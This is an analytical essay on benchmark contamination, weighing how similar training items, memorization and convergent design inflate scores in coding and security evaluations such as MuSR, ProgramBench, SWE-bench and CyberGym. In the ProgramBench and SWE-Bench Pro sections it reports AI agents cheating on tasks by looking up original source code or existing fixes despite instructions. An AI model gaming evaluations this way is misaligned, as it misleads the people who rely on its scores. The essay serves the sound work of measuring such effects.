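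An evaluator who relied on a text filter would discard the second puzzle as contaminated because its text is nearly identical to the first. But the puzzle is a good test of recitation, since a model that has memorized the first answer gets it wrong and a model that has learned to work backwards from the end of the game gets it right. It isn't a good test of structural novelty, because the same method solves both versions. Its generalization difficulty is also low, because the new strategy is a tiny edit of the old one.

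A task can combine known parts in an unfamiliar way. Web programmers know how to cache pages (keep copies of recent ones so the server needn't rebuild them) and how to check whether a user may see a page. If they combine the two, the server may send a cached page to someone who lost access an hour ago. There are thousands of similar examples of each part, and the difficulty is entirely in how the parts interact.

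Distance to the nearest training item works badly here, because no single item resembles the whole program. The information measure works better. Pointing to one position in a corpus of 22 trillion tokens takes about 45 bits, since $\log_2(22 \times 10^{12}) \approx 44.3$, so about 500 bits are enough to specify the positions and lengths of ten reused parts. If the whole program has a complexity of 20,000 bits and the code that joins the parts adds 1,000 bits, the training data leave at most 7.5% of the program unexplained. If the joining code adds 10,000 bits, the limit rises to 52.5%.

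These figures are invented, and they ignore effort. A long mathematical proof can be described briefly as the first one a proof checker accepts when every possible proof is tried in order. That description is little longer than the theorem and the checker, but the search might take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, a combination of known parts may need only a few bits of new information and still be extremely hard to find. Chollet treats computational efficiency separately. Evaluators should too, and should not call a target easy merely because little in it is new.

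### What copyright law filters out

Courts have also had to decide which similarities between two programs should count. The best-known American answer comes from a dispute between two software companies, Computer Associates and Altai. A trial judge found that version 3.4 of Altai's program OSCAR infringed the copyright in Computer Associates' CA-SCHEDULER, and awarded Computer Associates $364,444. Altai accepted that judgment. It had meanwhile rewritten OSCAR as version 3.5, which the judge found was not substantially similar to CA-SCHEDULER.

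The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed about version 3.5. Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, set out the abstraction–filtration–comparison test. First, the court describes the original program at several levels, from individual instructions up to its general purpose. Next, it removes everything that copyright doesn't protect, including elements dictated by efficiency or outside requirements and elements taken from the public domain. Finally, it compares what is left with the other program.

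The computer scientist Philip Greenspun gives examples of what the second step removes. One is a call to a standard library that offers the only way to put text on a phone's screen. Another is the use of a relational database in a program for a big company, because the industry expects it. The step also removes widely accepted programming practices, which he expects lawyers and experts to argue about a good deal.

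For two date parsers, the filter would remove nearly everything except names, error messages and perhaps some unusual arrangement of the code.

An evaluator needs most of what the court removes. In a copyright case, the court decides whether one author took another's expression. Similarity forced by constraints is poor evidence of that, since an independent author would have produced it too, and protecting it would give the first author control over the function itself. The evaluator asks whether knowing one program helps a model write the other. Knowing the range checks and the leap-year rule helps most, because every later parser will need them. The invented names that a court would keep hardly help unless the company's tests check them.

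### The chardet rewrite

A dispute over chardet, a small Python library that guesses which character encoding a text file uses, raised both the legal question and the evaluator's question. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a license that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Its longtime maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it with Claude in five days and released the result as version 7.0.0 on 2 March 2026, under the much more permissive MIT license. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code far too well to call the new version independent.

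Blanchard replied with a score from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and formatting and looks for shared runs of tokens. He first gave the maximum similarity to the previous release as 1.29%, and in *chardet rewrite controversy* he now gives it as 1.30%, with an average of 0.04%. A second tool, Copydetect, gave an average of 3.30% and a maximum of 59.21%, but that maximum comes from a three-line startup script of a kind that almost any Python package contains.

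The average JPlag score is nearly useless here because the two programs differ so much in size. JPlag found 47 matching tokens, and if those are 1.30% of the smaller program, version 7.0.0, then that program has about 3,600 tokens. The average score is twice the number of matching tokens divided by the combined length, so 0.04% implies a combined length of about 235,000 tokens. Even if every token of version 7.0.0 had matched, the average would have been only about 3%. Similarly, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 in Blanchard's table have an average similarity of just 3.30%, although he says the detection code carried over unchanged. Their maximum similarity is 80.05%.

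The maximum of 1.30% is a fair measure of shared wording, and it is low. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested what such a score can prove. They had coding agents rewrite six Python projects from scratch, three times with each of three models, with the original code in the agent's workspace. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag and six below 5%. Three identical runs of one model on one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Unrelated rewrites scored as much as 10.5% against each other, so a score of 1.3% could occur with or without access to the original.

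The same experiment also comes close to measuring constraint-driven similarity. For each project, one member of the team wrote a fresh program from a description of what it had to do, and accepted it only if its JPlag similarity to the original was 0%. On average, these programs still used 54% of the original's outside libraries, the same share as the agents' rewrites, compared with 9.8% for unrelated projects. A face-swapping program needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it. A court would not treat the 54% as evidence of copying, but the gap of about 44 percentage points shows an evaluator how much two programs can share because of the task, even when a token comparison finds nothing. This estimate may be too high, since there was only one such program per project and its author had read the originals. Shared libraries are also a rather shallow kind of structure.

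Blanchard applies the Altai test to his own program and concludes that nothing protectable survived. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running score, while the new one passes the file through 12 sequential stages. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the old license. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably the right analysis of the copyright question. Blanchard says no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

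Suppose that Blanchard is right about the law, and that he had kept version 7.0.0 private and given it to an evaluator as a held-out target. A token comparison with the older versions would have suggested it was new. But Blanchard defends its design partly by comparing it with three other encoding detectors, from Mozilla, Google and IBM. All of them first look for a marker at the start of the file, then rule out encodings in which the file's bytes would be invalid, then score the remaining candidates by how often characters occur. Blanchard calls these "convergent solutions". That is only partly accurate, because IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research paper as the original chardet, though detectors with a common source can also help a model. Claude could also describe the old chardet's architecture from memory in considerable detail, with several mistakes.

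A model asked to write a working encoding detector would therefore have had plenty of help. It would have had less help matching the new version's speed, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) gives as 41 times that of version 6.0.0. The old design became slower with every language that Blanchard added, so a model that reproduced it would have been too slow.

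## Coding and reasoning tests: similar items in the training data

An evaluator who asks a closed model for an encoding detector can only guess how many similar detectors the model has learned from and how much they helped. Both questions are easier to study with Olmo 3, because its developers published its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched that data for items similar to test items, which bears on premise 3. They then trained models on such items to see whether scores rose, which bears on premise 4. They posted their results in February 2026 and revised them substantially in November.

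### Relatives of test items in Olmo 3's data

The team searched about 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. A program ranked documents by how close in meaning they were to each test item. One language model judged the closest matches, a stronger one checked the hits, and people labeled a sample of 190 pairs.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did about 76% of the CodeForces items (77.5% in the February version). When the team counted only the closest document for each item, the shares fell to 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces. The team searched only 1% of the pretraining text, and searching the rest would probably find more duplicates.

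"Duplicate" has a broad meaning here, especially for CodeForces. The judge accepted a training problem if it gave significant algorithmic insight into a major part of the test problem. When the team sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements but the same algorithm. Only 10% and 19% were paraphrases in the same language. The 76% is therefore a poor measure of leaked questions. The broad meaning is useful for premise 3, though, because an algorithm is the kind of feature that a solution depends on.

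In one MBPP item, for example, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In a similar item in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighboring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. Both solutions go through the input once, keeping a running total and starting over when it falls below zero.

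The study's closest link to convergent design is its point that such pairs can arise without anyone leaking a test. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, a version of the study that came between the other two, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) write that the pairs can result from "independent reinvention of similar examples".

The study doesn't count how many of its pairs arose in this way, and individual cases can be hard to classify. One MBPP item asks for a function that reverses only the vowels in a string. The search found a Java program for the same task with a comment dating it to 2018, three years before MBPP appeared, so it can't have come from MBPP. But the program tests its function on the word "leetcode", the name of a popular website for practice problems. The program and the MBPP item may both derive from an exercise on that site, in which case their similarity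 would be due to common descent.

Premise 3 also failed for MuSR, one of the four tests that the team examined. MuSR contains long murder mysteries that a program and a language model generated from trees of facts, and the search found nothing like them in Olmo 3's data. ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, had the opposite problem. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of its puzzles, and of 70% or more of the larger ones. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the finished model.

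### What happens when a model trains on relatives

A similar item in the training data doesn't necessarily help. For an MBPP item on the volume of a sphere, the search found a short function in another language that multiplies by (4/3). In C and closely related languages, dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, so the function's answers are a quarter too small.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies of one half or semantic duplicates they had made of it. The training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The team then scored the model on both halves, with the unused half serving as a held-out test. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

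| Test | Training material | Before | Practiced half | Held-out half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 66.0 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 36.9 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 |

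The clearest result is on MuSR, where the model gained about 20 points both on mysteries it had trained on and on mysteries it had not, whether the training material was exact or reworked. Training on documents that were close in meaning but not duplicates left the score between 65.3% and 68.6%. The gain evidently came from training on the same kind of problem rather than on the same general subject.

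On MBPP, training on exact copies raised scores by 17 points on the practiced half and 2 on the held-out half, which looks like memorization. Training on semantic duplicates raised them by 9 and 7 points, respectively. The 7-point gain is only about twice the standard error of a single score, and according to the February version, the two halves differed by 6 points before any training on duplicates. The MBPP result supports the same conclusion as the MuSR result but is too weak to establish the premise on its own.

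Training on reworked ZebraLogic puzzles either left scores on the held-out half unchanged or lowered them. The worst results came from puzzles in which the team had shuffled the clues, swapped the categories (colors for shapes, say) and paraphrased the text. The team tentatively suggests that these changes together made the training puzzles too different from the test. The results are also harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of many of these puzzles, so its starting score was not that of a model new to them.

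These runs concentrated on duplicates far more heavily than ordinary training does. The team therefore ran another experiment with a dose taken from its search. For a typical MBPP item, about 4 in 10,000 training documents were semantic duplicates. The team took 125 MuSR mysteries, made four duplicates of each and swapped the resulting 500 examples into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. Three base models trained on this mixture, and a copy of each trained on the ordinary examples alone. After ten passes through the data, their scores on the held-out mysteries were:

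| Model | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The February version found a gain of only about 5 points for Olmo 3 and none for Qwen3, and it called the evidence for this kind of generalization mixed. The revised results are much stronger, but roughly half of Olmo 3's final gap comes from the copy without duplicates getting worse. After five passes, that copy was slightly ahead, at 57.4% against 56.5% for the model with duplicates, and it then fell to 51.0%. Qwen3.5 is better evidence because its gap was already 12.6 points after five passes.

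Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and Olmo 3 started at 49.8%. The duplicates may largely have taught it how to answer this kind of question at all. The amount of duplication was also realistic only for short Python exercises. Olmo 3's data apparently contained no natural duplicates of the murder mysteries.

### Is shallow generalization good enough?

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow generalization because they extended to new items from the same test but mostly not to related tests. A natural objection is that this is still generalization. A model that solves mysteries it has never seen has learned something, and a company that wants such mysteries solved doesn't care whether the model can do anything else. Developers might also try to cover every common task in training, so that users rarely need the model to generalize further.

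The team accepts this view as valid but replies that developers should then say openly that they are covering tasks in advance. It adds that nobody knows how far even perfect coverage would substitute for handling unfamiliar cases. That reply seems right but incomplete. The objection is about what people want from a model, while the argument about held-out targets is about what a score is evidence for. A high score on the second half of MuSR is good evidence of how the model would score on a third batch from the same generator, but it is misleading to report it as a measure of reasoning in general.

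The study shows fairly well that training on similar items raises scores on held-out items, but its evidence that the benefit stops there is weaker. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 stayed at about 28% on True Detective, another set of mysteries. But True Detective's creators describe it as challenging even for GPT-4, so a model with 7 billion parameters may have been too weak to show any benefit. For ZebraLogic, the related test was ARC Challenge, a set of general science questions that have little to do with logic grids. The closest match was HumanEval, whose exercises are much like those in MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger gain than on MBPP itself. The team suggests that MBPP's varied solutions forced the model to learn something more general.

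### When the held-out half makes no difference

Suppose a developer cheated and trained on the test items themselves. If an honest competitor who used only the official training items did equally well, holding out the test items would have made no difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared these two cases directly. They define the oracle performance gap as

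$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

where both scores are accuracy on the test items, $P_{\text{test}}$ for a model trained on those items and $P_{\text{train}}$ for a model trained on the official training items.

The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. On four tests, including grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and medical exam questions (HeadQA), scores after training on the training items were within about 1% of scores after training on the test items. On MATH, for example, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models reached 74.04% after training on the training items and 74.00% after training on the test items.

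Chen and colleagues conclude that the test items are probably redundant, meaning that they contain little that the training items don't. Their own comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, makes this less certain. With that method, the same model scored 42.0% on MATH after training on the training items and 64.2% after training on the test items. The two sets of items were just as similar to each other as before, so similarity alone can't explain why the gap vanished under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives a model much less to memorize, since the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. It may also have mostly brought out ability that the model already had, because a tenth of the training items was enough to reach 73.64%. (The supervised comparison has its own problem, as the untouched model scored 68.8% and both kinds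 of imitation made it worse.)

Another of their experiments tested the effect of distance more directly. They trained models on 2,000 problems from the center of one cluster of similar problems and tested them on five groups that were progressively further away in meaning. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group, 6.5 and 5 on the next two, and 1.25 on the fourth, and it lost 2.5 on the furthest. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The steady decline in both models is therefore more convincing than the fact that the last result was a loss.

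Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems to replace a familiar rule with an invented one, such as a different order of operations. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and in the example they analyze, it applied the usual rule instead of the new one. Practice on similar problems can therefore hurt accuracy when a new problem departs from the pattern. Some of the drop may be because invented rules are harder to follow. They used small models and did not test code generation.

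A study of benchmark saturation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, found that tests with private items saturate as fast as tests with public ones. A test is saturated when the best models' scores are so close to the maximum, or to each other, that it no longer distinguishes between them.

One would expect this if private items have many public relatives, but other explanations also fit. Models may have become better at the underlying tasks. Private items can also leak when evaluators send them to a developer's servers. And private tests may cover easier subjects or have attracted more attention from developers, either of which would hide a real benefit of secrecy. It would help to compare private tests that have common structures with private tests that have rare ones. If public relatives are the cause, the tests with rare structures should last longer.

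### Rebuilding whole programs

The similar items in these studies are short problems. A whole program combines thousands of decisions, so a model would have to reuse many pieces and also fit them together. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 open-source command-line programs, ranging from small utilities to FFmpeg (which converts video), the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter.

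A coding agent gets the compiled program and its documentation, and has up to six hours and 1,000 steps to write a replacement in any language. It can run the program freely but can't read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests then check whether the replacement behaves like the original. Another agent created these tests by running the original on many inputs and recording what it did. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, 770 tests and a repository almost eight years old. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, the tests exercise 79.7% of the original's lines on average.

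In the May 2026 launch results, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3%).

All these programs are public, and some are among the best known in the world. Critics have therefore called the benchmark invalid, saying that models trained on the answers. Press (2026), one of its creators, replies that models don't memorize the answers, since scores start near 0%. Low scores are good evidence that models can't recite whole programs, but much weaker evidence that remembering parts of them doesn't help. A program counts as solved only if every test passes, so a model could remember a great deal about SQLite and still score zero. For example, if a replacement had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently, it would pass them all only about 2% of the time.

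Low first scores also don't show that later scores can be trusted. Press makes the same argument about SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported problems in public Python projects. But models released more than two years after SWE-bench could reproduce some of its solutions.

Yang and colleagues tried to rule out recitation by requiring models to use a different programming language from the original. If recall of the original code mattered, scores should have fallen. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2% and the others hardly changed.

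The experiment was weaker than it looks. All 200 originals are in compiled languages, mainly Rust, Go, C and C++, but 36% of the solutions in the main test were already in Python, so the new rule changed nothing for them. The rule also pushed other solutions into Python (51% of them used it), where some models may be better. Most importantly, a new language prevents a model from copying text but not from reusing an algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether structural relatives helped.

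Other results suggest that the models were not reconstructing the originals from memory. Their programs tended to have few files and long functions, unlike the human code. In a separate run with internet access, where the instructions still forbade cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. Nearly all of those cases involved looking up the source code, which a model that remembered it well would have had little reason to do.

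Better-known programs also had no obvious advantage. Models did best on small utilities such as fzf and gron and badly on FFmpeg and PHP, about which people have written far more. But FFmpeg and PHP are also far larger, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from exposure. A fair experiment would match programs for size and complexity and vary only the number of similar public programs. Without one, premise 4 remains unproven for whole programs.

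### Chess engines and C compilers

Coding agents have also written chess engines in 17 programming languages, and in 2026 Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler. Many people had already built chess engines and C compilers, though neither project set out to rebuild a particular one.

The rules of chess and the general plan of a chess engine have been fixed for a long time. An engine needs a board representation, a legal move generator, a search that looks ahead assuming both sides play well, and a formula that scores the positions it reaches. Hobbyists have published such engines for decades, along with the number of positions a correct move generator should find at each depth. A programmer can use those numbers to find mistakes without understanding much about chess.

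A success in the seventeenth language therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. If the first 16 engines used the standard search, the next one probably tests whether the agent can write the same search in another language. That is still informative if the new language makes the task hard. But the 17 successes are not independent, just as separately written programs for one specification do not fail independently.

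A C compiler is much larger and has more parts that must fit together, but its design is just as familiar. It splits the source text into tokens, builds a syntax tree, checks the types, translates the program into an intermediate form and generates machine code. A public standard defines the language, textbooks cover every stage, and the programmer can compare results with existing compilers. ProgramBench includes a small C compiler, tinycc.

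Both projects are good evidence that agents can organize and finish a large piece of software, but weak evidence about software for which no such plan exists. Each project's specification gives the least guidance on quality, meaning how strongly the engine plays or how fast the compiled programs run. Familiar designs would more easily explain an engine or compiler that merely works than one that performs well beyond existing ones.

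### Private repositories and public fixes

Most professional programming consists of changing existing code. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 problems from public Python projects. The model receives a project and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, sometimes word for word.

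The same report describes a task on Django, a web framework, in which the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and then implemented it. Programming skill alone wouldn't reliably produce that name, so remembering it isn't evidence of skill. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, many of which involved tests for details that the description didn't mention. Such flaws make having seen a problem in training more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

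OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers had tried to limit models' exposure to its tasks during training. According to the software company Verdent, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public tasks, 858 that the designers hold back and 276 from private code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that the designers bought the private repositories from startups. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder signs of memorization than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

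The scores nevertheless became hard to interpret within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The company withdrew its recommendation. The software company Hyrax (2026) describes an analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had found the existing fix on the web or in the project's version history. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

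If the startup never published its code, the fix can't be on the public web, and the model is very unlikely to have trained on it. A success on a task from a private repository is therefore much better evidence against recitation than a success on a Django task. But if the evaluator leaves later changes in the version history that the agent receives, the agent can find the fix there as easily as in a public project.

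Keeping code private also doesn't keep structurally similar code out of the training data. A startup's code usually uses the same public frameworks and libraries as everyone else's, and much of it handles logins, payments, permissions and database queries. A missing permission check in a private billing system can resemble thousands of bugs in public code.

Comparing a model's results on the public and private tasks wouldn't show how much similar items in the training data help. The model might do worse on the private tasks because it had not seen the fixes, but also because the startup's code had poorer documentation or harder problems. If it did equally well on both, memorized fixes would probably not be important, but similar items could still be helping with both sets. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to sort the private tasks by how common their structure is. For example,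 a missing permission check would be treated as different evidence from a fault in a scheduling rule that only this startup uses, even if both came from the same private repository.

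## Security tests: new systems with familiar flaws

Training on other programmers' mistakes can lower a model's score on an ordinary programming test, but in a security test the target is a mistake. If separate programmers keep making the same mistake, a model trained on descriptions of earlier cases can look for it in a program it has never seen.

The clearest field evidence that they do comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. *NAME:WRECK* (dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, 2021) compared how different TCP/IP stacks (the software that connects a device to a network) handle one small feature of DNS, called message compression. A reply often contains the same name several times, so the standard lets the sender write it once and then point back to it. Before following such a pointer, the receiving program should check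 that it leads to a valid name earlier in the same message.

Across this and its previous projects, the team examined 15 stacks. Seven were vulnerable, six handled compression safely and two didn't support it, so more than half of the stacks with the feature (7 of 13) were vulnerable. Seven of the 15 stacks were new to the project, and four of those were vulnerable. The summary gives the vulnerable share of new stacks as 50%, perhaps because it includes an eighth product, a Nordic development kit listed in dos Santos and Oberman's slides *The Cost of Complexity*. The vendor dismissed the kit's flaws as being in experimental code.

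The team also lists 14 flaws in DNS compression from 2000 to 2020, in products as different as the network analyzer tcpdump, a Cisco phone and the VLC media player. Three of these come from the team's earlier work and concern stacks already among the seven. To help programmers avoid such mistakes, the team drafted a guide that appeared in 2022 as RFC 9267. Most of the mistakes it describes involve trusting something the sender supplied, such as a pointer, the length of a name or the number of records in the message.

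### Shared specification or shared code?

RFC 1035, the DNS standard that defines compression, describes it very briefly and doesn't warn about mistakes that are easy to make. It does say that a pointer refers to a "prior occurrence" of the name, so a careful reader could work out the missing check. Dos Santos and Oberman blame complex, ambiguous or outdated specifications, with security advice scattered over several documents.

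The flaws mostly support that explanation. The stacks come from different companies and projects, and their errors differ. Some programs didn't check where a pointer leads, while others miscalculated the length of the resulting name. Copied code would normally contain the same error in the same place. Zephyr's stack did begin as a version of another, called uIP, but dos Santos and colleagues found uIP vulnerable and Zephyr safe.

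Some borrowing is still likely. uIP and another stack, PicoTCP, both accept a looser marker for a pointer than the standard allows. This could be a sign of copying, although two programmers might easily take the same shortcut. Some programs also accept compression in protocols that don't officially use it, which the team attributes to reused code or a particular reading of the specifications.

Six of the stacks were safe, so programmers could follow the standard without making the mistake. All four stacks that the team dates to the 1990s were vulnerable, while Zephyr, which dates from 2015, was safe. Later programmers may have learned from earlier flaws, and a model can do the same. The team also published search queries that partly automate finding these mistakes in other programs. If a short query can find some of them, a model that has learned the pattern doesn't need much general ability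 to do so.

### How often researchers find the same flaw

Exodus Intelligence, a security company, had already reported one of the nine flaws that the team counted as new. The flaw was in a stack called IPnet, and the vendor had fixed it in 2016. It had no entry in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws, so an evaluator who checked only the catalog would have called it a zero-day.

Two studies from 2017 estimate how common such collisions are. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of them within a year. The gap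 may exist because many people search browsers at once, while the owners of a private stockpile have reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find.

Both estimates concern the same flaw in the same program, so a low rate doesn't rule out many similar flaws in different programs. Only one of the nine flaws in *NAME:WRECK* was a rediscovery, but five involved compression, which had been a source of flaws in other products for two decades. For an evaluator, rediscovery rates measure how often someone may already know about a supposedly secret flaw, not how many similar flaws exist elsewhere.

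### What happens at the training cutoff

Several tests of AI models use old flaws and compare a model's results on those disclosed before its training cutoff with its results on later ones. In *CyberGym* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs vast numbers of odd inputs to make them crash. An agent gets the code and a short description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. The best combination of agent and model in the original paper succeeded 11.9% of the time.

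That score is now out of date. A harder successor, *CyberGym-E2E* by Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), gives the agent only the code. The agent has to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it without breaking the program. On the first 615 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the best result under a fixed budget, 22.6%. On an expanded set of 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 65.9%.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, used 200 flaws from public vulnerability databases and set two separate tasks, demonstrating a known flaw and fixing it. The best 2025 scores were 18.0% and 34.0%. All three teams compared flaws from before and after a cutoff, with these success rates in percent:

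| Test | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4 | 18.8 |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 |
| SEC-bench, demonstrating | GPT-4o | 6.7 | 0 |
| SEC-bench, demonstrating | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 0 |
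| SEC-bench, fixing | GPT-4o | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| SEC-bench, fixing | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.0 | 13.3 |

None of the teams found convincing evidence of memorization, but some of these comparisons were too small to have much chance of finding any. SEC-bench used only 15 flaws on each side of the cutoff, so every difference in its rows is a single flaw. For GPT-5.2, the published percentages and p-value imply that the model solved six of roughly 46 flaws in the later group. A sample that small is compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of about 19 points. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are better evidence, because the scores are nearly equal with and without a cost limit.

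Another problem with the dates in CyberGym-E2E is that it sorts tasks by the disclosure date of the intended flaw, but agents often found a different one. GPT-5.4 repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks but eliminated the intended crash in only 22.2%. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the figures were 19.2% and 7.6%. CyberGym-E2E reasonably counts any real flaw as a success. But if an agent working on a pre-cutoff task finds a flaw that nobody had reported, the comparison still counts that success as pre-cutoff.

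### Why equal scores are ambiguous

Suppose the samples were large and every agent found the intended flaw. Equal scores would still have two quite different explanations. Imagine that three things contribute to a model's score: general skill $g$, help from similar flaws in the training data $r$, and memory of the particular flaw $m$. Before the cutoff all three can contribute, and after it only the first two can. If the two sets are otherwise equally hard, then

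$$\text{score before} - \text{score after} = m + (r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}).$$

If similar flaws help equally on both sides, $r$ cancels, so equal scores show that $m$ is zero but not how much $r$ contributes to them.

For example, suppose a model solves 20% of flaws from before the cutoff and 20% of flaws from after it. All 20 points might come from general skill, or 5 might come from skill and 15 from resemblance to other flaws. The cutoff comparison would look the same in both cases. Testing the model on later flaws with no close relatives would distinguish them, provided those flaws were no harder in other ways, because the model would score 20% in the first case and 5% in the second.

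Equal scores on earlier and later flaws don't strictly rule out memorization. Published flaws accumulate each year, so a later flaw may have more related flaws in the training data than an earlier one had, which could make up for the lack of a memorized answer. Later flaws could also be easier, or they could be harder because programmers tend to find and fix the obvious ones first.

Later flaws in these tests very probably resemble earlier ones. In CyberGym, three of the 28 crash types account for about 60% of the tasks, and the most common, reading past the end of a block of memory, accounts for 30.4%. In SEC-bench, four projects supply 115 of the 200 flaws, so a "new" flaw is often in a program with many recorded ones, and the 200 flaws provide fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. CyberGym, SEC-bench and CyberGym-E2E all mainly cover errors in how C and C++ programs use memory,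 because automatic tools can detect those reliably.

Crash type is a crude measure of similarity, though, because it identifies the final failure but not what led to it. Two programs can read past the end of memory for unrelated reasons, and an agent may have to follow the data through many functions to find the cause. Shi and colleagues found that agents often reached the right area of the code but couldn't trace the full path from the input to the crash. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws when it was given a crashing input and a crash report, but scored 19.2% when it had to find a flaw on its own. The typical repair changes seven lines in one file and may well be familiar. Finding where to make the repair is often the hard part, and the crash type doesn't show how familiar that search is.

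### Holding out a whole class of flaw

A cutoff holds out individual flaws. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and held out entire classes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read code, reason about it and name the type of flaw, if any, from CWE, a public list of software weaknesses. The fine-tuning data left out six of the 24 classes in the Python test and 14 of the 45 in the C and C++ test.

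The model did about as well on the held-out classes as on the full tests. Its F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1, went from 0.723 to 0.719 in Python and from 0.737 to 0.776 in C. A version trained to answer without reasoning did better on the full tests, but its score fell from 0.797 to 0.497 on the held-out classes in Python and from 0.784 to 0.683 in C. Reasoning evidently helped the model apply its training to classes with new names.

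It is harder to say how new those classes were, because CWE is a hierarchy and one class can be a broader version of another. In a separate test on whole projects, Nie and colleagues merged two classes into a third because it was their parent, and merged two others because people can use the labels interchangeably. If a model is trained on one of these classes and tested on a related one, only the label is new. The team removed overlaps between training and test data with a 20-token n-gram filter, which misses reworded duplicates. Samples are also scarce in places, with only 142 in the entire Python test.

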